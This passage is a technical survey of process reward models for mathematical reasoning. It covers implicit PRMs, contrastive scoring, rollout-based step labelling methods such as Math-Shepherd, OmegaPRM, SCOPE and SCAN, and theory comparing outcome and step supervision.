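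### The implicit PRM

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, start with two copies of one language model. The reference model stays fixed, and training changes the other copy. The reward for a complete solution *y* is

*r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

where π(*y*) is the solution's likelihood under the trained model, π_ref(*y*) is its likelihood under the reference model, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

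Training uses only outcome labels. It can use the usual loss for an outcome reward model (ORM), with 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*)) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. It can also use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the rewards of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Either way, the model is an ORM whose score comes from likelihoods instead of an extra output.

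The logarithm of a product is a sum, so *r*(*y*) is a sum over the tokens of the solution. The reward for a step is the part of that sum that falls on the step's tokens. Here is solution B of the pen problem with invented likelihoods and β = 1:

| Step | Reference model | Trained model | Step reward | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.39 | −1.29 |
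| 32 × 2 = 64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 | −1.40 |

The whole solution has a reward of −1.40, most of it from the wrong subtraction. Yuan and colleagues call the model an implicit process reward model (PRM) because nobody trained it to score steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name more loosely, for any PRM that doesn't need step labels, including FreePRM.

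### What the running sum measures

The running sum has an exact meaning. Let *p* be a prefix and *c* a continuation that completes it, so that *y* is *p* followed by *c*.

1. Rearranging the definition of the reward gives exp(*r*(*y*)/β) = π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*).
2. Each likelihood splits into two factors: π(*y*) = π(*p*) × π(*c* | *p*), and the same for π_ref.
3. Now sample continuations from the reference model and average exp(*r*/β) over them. The average is the sum over all *c* of π_ref(*c* | *p*) × [π(*p*) π(*c* | *p*)] / [π_ref(*p*) π_ref(*c* | *p*)].
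4. The factor π_ref(*c* | *p*) cancels. What remains is π(*p*) / π_ref(*p*), times the sum of π(*c* | *p*) over all continuations, which is 1.
5. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

running sum at *p* = β log[π(*p*) / π_ref(*p*)] = β log E[exp(*r*(*y*)/β) | *p*]

where E is the average over the reference model's continuations. Yuan and colleagues prove the same identity by working backwards from the last token.

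Suppose β = 1, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and 70% of the reference model's continuations are correct before a mistaken step and 5% after it. The right-hand side is log(0.7e + 0.3) = 0.79 before the step and log(0.05e + 0.95) = 0.08 after it, so the step's score is about −0.71. This is close to the change in value, −0.65.

The running sum is 0 before the first step, so the reference model's average of exp(*r*/β) over all its solutions must be exactly 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would make that average larger, so a likelihood ratio can represent them only after a constant is subtracted from the rewards for each problem. The constant is 0.62 if the reference model solves the problem half the time. The running sums become 0.17 and −0.54, but the slip's score is still −0.71 because the constant cancels.

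The running sum is not an ordinary average of the rewards, and how far it departs from one depends on β. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always lies between the average reward and the highest reward that any continuation can earn. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. With the same success rates and rewards, and leaving out the constant:

| β | Before the slip | After the slip | Reward for the slip |
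|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.05 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 | −0.13 |

The paper presents this middle position as an advantage, because the average rates a sound step too low if the solver often fails later, and the maximum rates a bad step too high if one lucky continuation succeeds. But a number between two poor estimates isn't necessarily better than both. The paper's experiments use β = 0.05, at which the slip barely shows in the table. However, a trained model may learn rewards other than 1 and 0, and how much the slip matters depends on the gap between those rewards relative to β.

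A more serious limitation is that the identity holds for the learned reward whether or not that reward reflects correctness. The derivation doesn't use labels, so it would hold even if the second model had been trained on unrelated text. A prefix gets the right score only if the learned reward is right across the solutions the reference model could write from there, and training checks only a handful of solutions per problem.

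### Best-of-N results and training cost

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on about 33,000 mathematical problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the reference model. They then used each reward model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. Three solvers generated these solutions.

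For comparison, they trained two other PRMs on the same problems and solutions. One used Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by completing the solution from that step several times. The other used AutoPSV, which trains a verifier on outcome labels and then uses it to label steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three solvers and three sample sizes.

| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy |
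|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 39.1% |
| Likelihood under the reference model alone | 45.8% |
| AutoPSV | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd method | 47.8% |
| Best of the open reward models tested | 49.1% |
| Implicit PRM, ordinary ORM loss | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% |

Two other losses, NCA and KTO, gave 49.4% and 45.7%, so the method didn't beat the baselines with every loss. Choosing by the likelihoods of the reference model alone (second row of the table) achieved 6.7 of the 11.3 points that the best implicit PRM gained over a single sample. Yuan and colleagues had not trained this model on their outcome labels, but it had undergone preference learning, which can itself give a model an implicit reward. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the reference model had already learned.

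Results also varied with the solver. For the strongest one, with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 70.6% when the implicit PRM trained with the ordinary loss selected from 4 samples to 67.2% when it selected from 64. On average this PRM did worse than majority voting, but weighting the votes by its scores did better than either method alone. Unlike DPO, the ordinary loss doesn't need pairs of solutions, and it still improved all three solvers' answers when Yuan and colleagues trained with only one solution per problem.

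The strongest argument for the implicit PRM is that it saves computation. If a solution has ten steps and the Math-Shepherd method samples eight completions from each, labelling that solution takes 80 completions, while an outcome label takes none. Across data collection and training, the Math-Shepherd method needed 38.8 times as much computation as the implicit PRM with the ordinary loss.

Some of this saving is lost later, because scoring a solution takes two models. Total computing time for sampling and scoring was about 50% higher than with an ordinary PRM when the solver was small, and 10% higher with the 70-billion-parameter solver. Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model at scoring time without losing accuracy. They justify this by treating the reference model as one that gives every token the same probability, so that it contributes only a constant. That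 constant cancels exactly only between steps of the same length, so the measured accuracy is a better justification than this argument.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether step labels would help. After training the DPO version on outcomes, they trained it further on step labels from their Math-Shepherd baseline, raising the rewards of steps labelled good and lowering those of steps labelled bad. Average accuracy over the nine settings went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best. The labels also came from final answers, like the rest of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether human labels, which can mark a wrong step in a solution with the right answer, would have helped.

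### Finding the wrong step

Training adjusts the reward for the whole solution, which is what best-of-N accuracy depends on, but locating an error depends on how that reward is divided among the steps. In the example above, a model that gave each step of solution B a reward of −0.47 would have the same total of −1.40 and the same loss, but its scores would not show where the error is.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that outcome training leaves the step rewards "weakly identified". The identity fixes the score of every prefix only once the rewards of all possible continuations are known. With few solutions per problem, many ways of dividing the reward among steps fit the data equally well, and the model may learn one that rewards formatting or phrases that happen to be common in correct solutions.

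They instead train the prefixes directly, dividing the running sum by the number of tokens so far and training the result, at every token, to predict the solution's outcome. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this raised average F1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, from 25.4 to 39.1, but raised best-of-N accuracy only from 26.3% to 28.1%. The larger gain in F1 supports their diagnosis, since the original method already trained the totals. However, the new target is the one an ordinary ORM uses, so this method trains the implicit PRM much like any other ORM, although its scores still come from likelihoods.

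A likelihood ratio also has no natural cut-off between good steps and bad ones. To test an implicit PRM on ProcessBench, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares several rules, such as the difference between successive scores or the ratio between them after they are converted to probabilities. For each model, it uses the rule and threshold that give the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of the test.

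Another result from Yuan and colleagues suggests that the learned rewards can be badly wrong over the full range of possible solutions. The trained model in an implicit PRM can still generate solutions, so they tested it on MATH-500 problems. By the definition of the reward, π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). If exp(*r*/β) were higher on average for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, the trained model would solve more problems than the reference model. Instead, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO.

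If those accuracies hold for solutions sampled at random, the average of exp(*r*/β) was 0.258 / 0.452 = 0.57 for correct solutions and 0.742 / 0.548 = 1.35 for incorrect ones. The identity equates a prefix's score with this kind of average, which here was higher for the incorrect solutions. A few solutions with extreme rewards can dominate such an average, which would explain why the model could still rank ordinary samples well. KTO gave the worst reward model but was the only loss that improved the model's accuracy as a solver, to 46.6%.

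### Does learning from outcomes need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions outcome labels are not inherently much worse than step labels. In their setting, each step earns a reward, and a solution's reward is the sum of its step rewards. Process supervision reveals the reward for each step, while outcome supervision reveals only the sum.

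Their method for outcome data is simple. The learner considers a set of candidate functions that assign a reward to each step, and picks the one whose totals are closest to the observed totals, by squared error. It then fills in the missing step rewards with this function and proceeds as if it had step labels. The main theorem concerns using the fitted function to predict the average total reward of some solver, which may differ from the one that produced the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the prediction is at most a constant times

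*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*R*/δ) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions in the data, and *R* is the number of candidate functions, which must include the true one.

The remaining quantity, *C*, measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new solver takes a step to how often the old solver took it. *C* is therefore large if the new solver often takes a step that is rare in the data. Learning from step labels also depends on *C*, and surprisingly, learning from totals requires no stronger coverage condition.

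This is surprising because a fitted function could rate one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low and still get the total right. But suppose a task has two stages. The solver first chooses A1 or A2, arrives at the same situation either way, and then chooses B1 or B2. If the function gets all four totals right, the errors on B1 and B2 must each cancel the error on A1, so they are equal. By the same reasoning, the errors on A1 and A2 are equal. The function can therefore be wrong only by moving a fixed amount of reward from one stage to the other, which doesn't affect any total.

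This works because different routes pass through the same situation, and it can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose there are ten such choices, and the old solver takes each option half the time while the new one always takes the first. The new solver takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one, so *C* = 2. It produces its complete sequence of ten choices 2^10 = 1,024 times as often, and this larger ratio would matter if the data had to cover whole solutions.

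Language models don't fit this picture well because a model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions with different first lines never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions. In the example, *C* would rise from 2 to 1,024. Outcome labels would still be about as good as step labels in theory, but only because the guarantee for both is weak. In practice, reward models learn by recognising similar steps in different texts, which the theorem accounts for only through the choice of candidate functions.

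Because of the factor *H*^(3/2), *n* has to be eight times as large to keep the bound the same for solutions with twice as many steps. The bound is an upper limit and may overstate the need, but a result that holds "up to polynomial factors" is compatible with step labels being many times more efficient, which is what Lightman and colleagues observed.

The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human step labels don't add up this way, and no amount of data on totals would reveal the wrong steps in a false positive like solution C. Even where the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only accurate totals. The fitted function may have moved reward from one step to another, so it may not be able to find the first error.

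Jia and colleagues suggest that any experimental gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the training methods rather than from missing information in outcome labels. That is plausible when the aim is to produce more correct answers, but the evidence still favours step labels for locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, remained the strongest model overall on ProcessBench.

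Jia and colleagues also show in the same paper that progress, the change in value across a step, is safe to use as a reward because it always leaves the best strategy unchanged, whichever solver's values one uses. Using value itself as the reward can lead to a worse strategy. Suppose one first step leads to a position from which the best possible result is 0.6, and the solver used for measurement always gets 0.6. Another leads to a position from which 1.0 is possible, but that solver averages only 0.1. Adding up the values along the best route gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the first option and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for the second, so the worse option scores higher. Adding up progress gives 0.6 and 1.0, each minus the same starting value, so the better option scores higher.

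The step rewards of an implicit PRM have the safe form because they are differences between successive running sums and add up to the reward for the solution. This helps only if the reward for the solution is accurate. The PRIME method updates an implicit PRM on new outcome labels while a solver trains, which is meant to keep that reward accurate.

### Scoring a step by the answers it makes likely

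An implicit PRM compares two models on the same text. One can also use a single model and compare its predictions of the final answer with and without a step. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do this with the right answer *A* and several wrong answers *W*₁ to *W*ₘ. For a problem *q* and a step *s*, the score is

score = log[*p*(*A* | *q*, *s*) / *p*(*A* | *q*)] − average over *j* of log[*p*(*W*ⱼ | *q*, *s*) / *p*(*W*ⱼ | *q*)]

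Each logarithm is a pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one event becomes when another is known. The score is high if the step makes the right answer more likely and the wrong answers less likely.

The right answer to the pen problem is 60, and 64 can serve as the wrong one. Suppose that without the step, the model gives 60 a probability of 0.20 and 64 a probability of 0.10.

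| Step | Probability of 60 | Probability of 64 | Right-answer term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − 6 = 30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.92 | +1.61 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.39 | −2.77 |
| "The answer is a whole number of dollars" | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.41 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the purpose of the contrast. The remark makes every whole number more likely, so the right-answer term alone would reward it, but it does nothing to separate 60 from 64. In an ablation, a PRM trained with the right-answer term alone had a ProcessBench F1 of 15.5, one trained with the wrong-answer term alone had 24.7, and one trained with both had 39.5. (The full method scores 34.6 in the paper's main results, a difference Lee and colleagues don't explain, but the ranking would be the same with either figure.)

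Lee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to label the steps of 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset. They used four wrong answers per problem, mostly sampled from the model itself, and averaged the scores over four wordings of the prompt. They converted the scores to numbers between 0 and 1 and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on them. They compared these labels with labels from eight completions of each prefix, and with labels that add a measure of progress, following Setlur and colleagues.

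| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | MATH-500, best of 8 | Labelling time | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from eight completions | 27.7 | 45.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Value and progress | 36.6 | 47.2% | 117% | 238% |
| Contrastive score | 34.6 | 48.2% | 16% | 2% |
| Completions for the first step, contrastive score afterwards | 36.8 | 49.4% | 30% | 18% |

The model only has to read each step and the candidate answers, which takes far less time than writing new solutions. The mixed version in the last row is meant to address noise in the contrastive score early in a solution, when the answer is still many steps away. Replacing the mixed version's contrastive scores with random numbers lowered F1 to 18.7, so its good result doesn't come from the first-step completions alone.

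The advantage of contrastive labels over labels from completions depends partly on how the PRM learns from them. When Lee and colleagues trained the PRM to rank steps against each other instead of predicting each label, the labels from completions gave an F1 of 37.9 and the contrastive labels 35.6, but the contrastive labels did better in best-of-8 selection, with 46.2% against 44.0%. All the F1 scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold for each dataset using F1 on that same dataset. The scores are also well below that of the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels, although that PRM had a larger base model and different training data.

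Lee and colleagues' theoretical justification is weaker than their experiments. They argue that the score approximates the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart the model's predictions are before and after the step. But a divergence is never negative, while the scores range from about −3 to 3. They also treat the right answer as a typical prediction of the model after the step. This is reasonable for a good step but false for one that leads the model to a wrong answer, the kind that is most important for a PRM to recognise.

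The contrastive score is also narrower than value, because it measures how likely the answer is immediately after the step, whereas with value the solver can keep reasoning before it answers. A sound first step in a long problem may barely change that probability. Like progress, the contrastive score can also reward bad reasoning that reaches the right number, such as the last line of solution C.

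## Estimating a step's value by completing the solution many times

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to have a solver finish the solution several times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. Each completion is called a rollout. The method needs the correct final answer to each problem but no human step labels. However, it takes a lot of computation, and the labels it produces are noisy.

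### The Math-Shepherd algorithm

Most work of this kind follows a procedure set out by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer, and they label steps as follows:

1. Sample several solutions to a problem and split them into steps.
2. For each step, take the prefix that ends there and have a model, called the completer, write *N* rollouts from it.
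3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the correct one.
4. Turn the count of successes into a label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does.
5. Train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels.

In the pen problem, where the correct answer is 60, solution B might get these labels with *N* = 8 and invented counts:

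| Step of solution B | Rollouts that reach 60 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 × 2 = 64 | none needed, since the solution has ended | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of label correctly place the first error at step 2. If one of the eight rollouts from step 2 had rechecked the subtraction and reached 60, the soft label would have risen only to 0.125, but the hard label would have changed from 0 to 1, moving the apparent first error to step 3.

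Rollouts can also expose the error in solution C, which computes 36 − 6 = 20 and then uses the wrong price to reach the correct answer, 60. Most rollouts from its second step would use the right price and end at 40, so that step would probably get a hard label of 0. An outcome reward model (ORM) would have a target of 1 for the same step.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two small solvers, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. After removing duplicates they had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The completer was LLemma-7B, with eight rollouts per step, and they trained the PRM on hard labels. They then used it to choose among 256 solutions to each test problem. These are the results on MATH-500:

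| Solver | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

The PRM beat the ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points on MATH-500 but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K solutions have fewer steps, so an ORM already works well there.

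Wang and colleagues' PRM also chose better answers to MATH problems than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This doesn't show that rollout labels are better than human ones. The researchers give two other explanations: PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, while the test used solutions by much weaker open models, and the rollout dataset was four times as large.

To check the labels directly, the researchers marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human labels, as did 85% of those from a 13-billion-parameter completer. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with a reference solution, reached at most 76%. The agreement is good, but the sample was small and the problems were easy.

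### How noisy are eight rollouts?

If a fraction *p* of all possible rollouts from a prefix succeed, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a step is wrong but the solver notices and repairs the error 5% of the time, the step's hard label after eight rollouts will be "correct" with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 10% of rollouts succeed, its hard label after eight rollouts will be "wrong" with probability 0.9⁸ = 43%.

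The next table gives the chance of a hard label of 1 for different numbers of rollouts.

| Success rate from the prefix | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 70% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With more rollouts, fewer correct steps on hard problems are marked wrong, but more wrong steps are marked correct. With enough rollouts, almost every step would be marked correct, because a solver has some small chance of recovering from nearly any mistake. This explains why Wang and colleagues' hard labels became less accurate when they used more than four rollouts. They attribute the drop to false positives, meaning wrong steps labelled as correct.

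Requiring more than one success doesn't solve the problem. If a step needs at least two successes in eight rollouts, the wrong step in the example passes only 6% of the time, but the correct step fails 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million solutions, and the resulting PRMs got worse at choosing answers and at finding errors as the threshold rose. They recommend counting a step as wrong only if every rollout fails.

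Soft labels get more accurate with more rollouts, but slowly. When the true value is 0.50, the standard error of a soft label is 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.09 with 32. Even a perfect soft label would measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step itself is correct.

### The choice of completer

The same step can get different labels from different completers. Suppose one completer reaches the right answer in 30% of rollouts after the incorrect step 36 − 6 = 32, and another does so in 5%. The hard label marks a step as correct if any rollout reaches the right answer, so with eight rollouts it would mark this step as correct 94% of the time with the first completer and 34% of the time with the second.

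Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels on GSM8K. When they removed the problems containing the 160 test steps from the completer's training set, its labels became markedly worse, and they concluded that a completer should learn the problems in advance. This should help it avoid failures after correct steps, but a completer that has memorized a problem's answer could also reach it from a wrong prefix, which would hide the error.

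Xie and colleagues compared seven completers on PRM800K, which has harder problems than GSM8K, and found that stronger completers were not reliably better. Agreement with human labels was 61% to 67%, well below the 86% on GSM8K. The harder problems probably explain the gap, although the two studies also used different models and numbers of rollouts.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked at where such errors occur. They used four completers to label the solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first error according to these labels with the one marked by human experts. They also measured each completer's "self-confidence" on a problem, the share of its own solutions that reach the right answer.

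When self-confidence was low, the labels tended to place the error too early, because the completer failed even from correct prefixes. With a strong completer from the Qwen family, labels that placed the error too late were mostly on problems with high self-confidence, where the completer could repair a mistake. With a Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly across levels of self-confidence. Overall, the labels were more accurate when self-confidence was high, and the wrong ones in that group usually missed the true error by only a few steps.

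### Counting the computation

The number of rollouts is

problems × solutions per problem × steps per solution × rollouts per step

Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight rollouts from every step. If we take seven solutions per problem and assume eight steps per solution, the total is

500,000 × 7 × 8 × 8 = 224 million rollouts

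for 28 million step labels. Sampling the original solutions takes only 3.5 million generations, so nearly all the work goes into rollouts, which the researchers then throw away.

If an average rollout has 300 tokens, the total is about 67 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $13,000 to $67,000 at an assumed price of $0.20 to $1 per million tokens. Paying people to read the same 3.5 million solutions would cost about $8.75 million, at the earlier estimate of 5 minutes per solution and $30 an hour.

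| | Rollouts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per solution | $0.004 to $0.02 | $2.50 |
| Cost of 3.5 million solutions | $13,000 to $67,000 | $8.75 million |
| What the label records | whether the solver can still succeed | a person's judgment of the step |

Rollout labels cost over 99% less than human labels, but the last row shows that the two are not equally useful. In the comparison described earlier, Zhang and colleagues got a much better error-finder from human labels than from rollout labels, even though the rollout labels covered more than three times as many solutions. Rollouts are still expensive for an automatic method, so several groups have tried to use fewer of them.

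### OmegaPRM: searching for the first error

If only the first error matters, not every step needs to be tested. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find the first error by binary search. Their method, OmegaPRM, runs rollouts from the middle of a solution with a wrong final answer. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all of them fail, the search moves to the first half. The halving continues until one step remains.

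Suppose a solution has 16 steps and the first error is at step 7:

1. Rollouts from step 8 all fail, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
2. A rollout from step 4 succeeds, so the error is in steps 5 to 8.
3. A rollout from step 6 succeeds, so the error is at step 7 or 8.
4. Rollouts from step 7 all fail, so the error is at step 7.

This takes four probes of eight rollouts each, or 32 rollouts in total, while testing all 16 steps would take 128. The number of probes grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

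The method assumes that there are no false positives or false negatives. Every prefix before the first error must yield at least one success, and every prefix that contains the error must yield none. We can work out how often the search succeeds when this assumption fails, using the success rates from earlier examples and treating the probes as independent:

| Success rates | Binary search finds step 7 | Testing every step finds step 7 |
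|---|---|---|
| 70% from correct prefixes, 5% from flawed ones | 44% | 66% |
| 10% from correct prefixes, 5% from flawed ones | 14% | 2% |

On the moderate problem, binary search does worse because the prefixes ending at steps 7 and 8 must both fail, while testing every step needs only the one ending at step 7 to fail. On the hard problem, testing every step almost always stops too early because all six correct prefixes must produce a success, while binary search tests only two of them. Binary search therefore takes less computation and is not always less accurate, but neither method is reliable on hard problems with eight rollouts.

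Luo and colleagues reduce the noise by choosing suitable problems. They sample 32 solutions to each problem and drop the problem if all or none are correct. They also keep the rollouts from each search in a tree and use them as new solutions to search. The selection favours rollouts that end in a wrong answer although they started from a prefix with a high success rate, since the solver should have avoided those mistakes. This is similar to the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that Lightman and colleagues gave to human labellers. Each candidate has a score of

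α^(1 − *s*) × β^(length / *L*)

where *s* is the success rate from the prefix, and the constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and *L* = 500 tokens. For a rollout of 500 tokens, the score is 0.84 if *s* is 0.9 and 0.52 if *s* is 0.2. A further term favours prefixes that the search has visited less often.

The experiments used the MATH training problems of Lightman and colleagues (12,000 before filtering), with up to 100 searches per problem. The program cut each solution into about 16 pieces of roughly equal length, without regard to meaning. The PRM was trained on 1.5 million step labels. Gemini Pro answered 69.4% of MATH-500 correctly when each answer was chosen by a PRM-weighted vote over 64 samples.

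The paper's abstract compares that figure with 51%, the accuracy of a single answer. Most of the difference comes from voting, since an unweighted vote reached 67.2%. The PRM added 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on Math-Shepherd labels added nothing.

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same computation that produced 200,000 when they tested every step, a 75-fold gain. Binary search on a 16-step solution can account for only a fourfold gain. If testing every step took eight rollouts per label, OmegaPRM got about nine labels from each rollout, so most of the gain must come from how it reuses rollouts and counts labels. In a later comparison on 100 problems, described below, OmegaPRM used about half as many GPU hours as Math-Shepherd.

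Choosing a better starting point can speed up the search a little more. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that, across 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first error correlated strongly with the difficulty of the problem. Its search therefore starts at a position that depends on difficulty instead of at the midpoint. In one example, the search takes two probes instead of three.

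### SCOPE: merging equivalent steps

Rollouts used only to estimate a step's value don't add to the training data. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids such rollouts by sampling many complete solutions to the same problem and looking for steps they share. If 50 solutions begin with the same two steps and 48 of them reach the right answer, the estimated value after those steps is 0.96.

The difficulty is that solutions rarely word a step in the same way. "36 − 6 = 30" and "Taking the 6 free pens from 36 leaves 30" mean the same thing but don't match as text. SCOPE handles this in three stages:

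1. A language model translates each step into Python code.
2. A program puts the code into a standard form. It renames the variables, sorts the terms of sums and products, and evaluates constant expressions, so that `x = 5 * 3` and `result = 3 * 5` become identical.
3. The program merges identical steps into a prefix tree, in which solutions share a path for as long as their steps match.

Each step's label is either the share of solutions passing through that step that end correctly, or a hard label for whether any of them does. Xu and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept only problems that the solver got right more than 75% but less than 100% of the time. This gave them 196,000 training solutions with 1.4 million step labels.

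On a sample of 100 problems, OmegaPRM took 9.8 times as many GPU hours as SCOPE, and Math-Shepherd took 19.8 times as many, which is the basis for the claim that SCOPE needs 5% of Math-Shepherd's computation. In the paper's breakdown, translating the steps into code takes 280 GPU hours, more than the 192 for writing the solutions, because the model that translates has 32 billion parameters and the model that writes the solutions has 7 billion.

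The PRM trained on these labels averaged an F1 of 54.4 on ProcessBench, close to the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K. In best-of-8 selection, it chose a correct answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for majority voting.

How much the merging contributes is less clear. After merging, the tree still had 65.5% as many points as there were original steps, so on average only about 1.5 steps share each point. A step that no other solution shares gets its own solution's outcome label. When the translation into code was skipped and steps were merged only if their text matched, the figure was 92%, so almost nothing merged, yet F1 was still 50.6. Most of the performance therefore came from something else, perhaps the choice of problems, since Xu and colleagues observed that the distribution of success rates strongly affected the PRM.

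Merging more steps can also reduce performance. About 27% of steps contain only an explanation and translate into comments without code. SCOPE keeps these steps separate. Leaving them out of the tree, or treating them all as identical, merged many more steps but lowered F1 to 44.6.

Another limitation of SCOPE, which Math-Shepherd doesn't share, is that it can find errors only in solutions with wrong final answers. A solution with the right answer counts as a success passing through each of its own steps, so all its hard labels are 1. All three steps of solution C would be labeled correct, as they would be for an ORM. Xu and colleagues also say that code represents arithmetic well but may not capture abstract algebra or advanced calculus.

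### SCAN: using the solver's success rate to clean the labels

Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, uses rollouts only where they are likely to be informative. It starts with problems the solver usually gets right. SCAN adds solutions with the right answer to the training data as error-free without checking them, because right answers reached through flawed reasoning are rare on such problems and checking a ten-step solution would take 80 rollouts. It runs rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer.

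SCAN then uses soft labels for the two steps before the apparent first error and hard labels for earlier steps. The steps just before the apparent error are the most doubtful because a strong solver often repairs the true error at first and fails only a step or two later. To make labels from weak and strong solvers easier to compare, SCAN also divides each soft label by the solver's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1.

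For example, suppose a solver gets a problem right 80% of the time and the true error is at step 5:

| Step | Rollouts that succeed | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (true error) | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31 |
| 6 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 / 0.80 = 0.16 |
| 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels put the error at step 7. The SCAN labels drop sharply at step 5, so a PRM can learn that something went wrong there.

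The smaller of two datasets contains 101,000 solutions to MATH training problems, written and labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ding and colleagues estimate that this took 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. A PRM trained on this dataset had an average ProcessBench F1 of 56.8. Adding a similar number of solutions from two other models raised the score to 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

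The reported improvement of 39.2 points, from 19.9 to 59.1, doesn't measure the effect of cleaning the labels, because 19.9 is the score of the base model when prompted to look for errors, before any training as a PRM. In the ablation, which does measure that effect, each change to the labels improved both error-finding and answer selection. Without these changes, the PRM soon began to overfit the noise.

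The average F1 also does not show a weakness on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the better SCAN model located the first error in 44.2% of flawed solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. However, it passed only 47.8% of the flawless solutions, while the PRM800K model passed 87.3%. The SCAN model finds more errors partly because it flags more solutions overall, including many more flawless ones. SCOPE has a similar pattern, passing 59.3% of the flawless solutions. Both methods train mainly on problems that the solver usually gets right, which may leave the PRM with too few examples of correct reasoning on difficult ones.

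### Correcting labels before and during training

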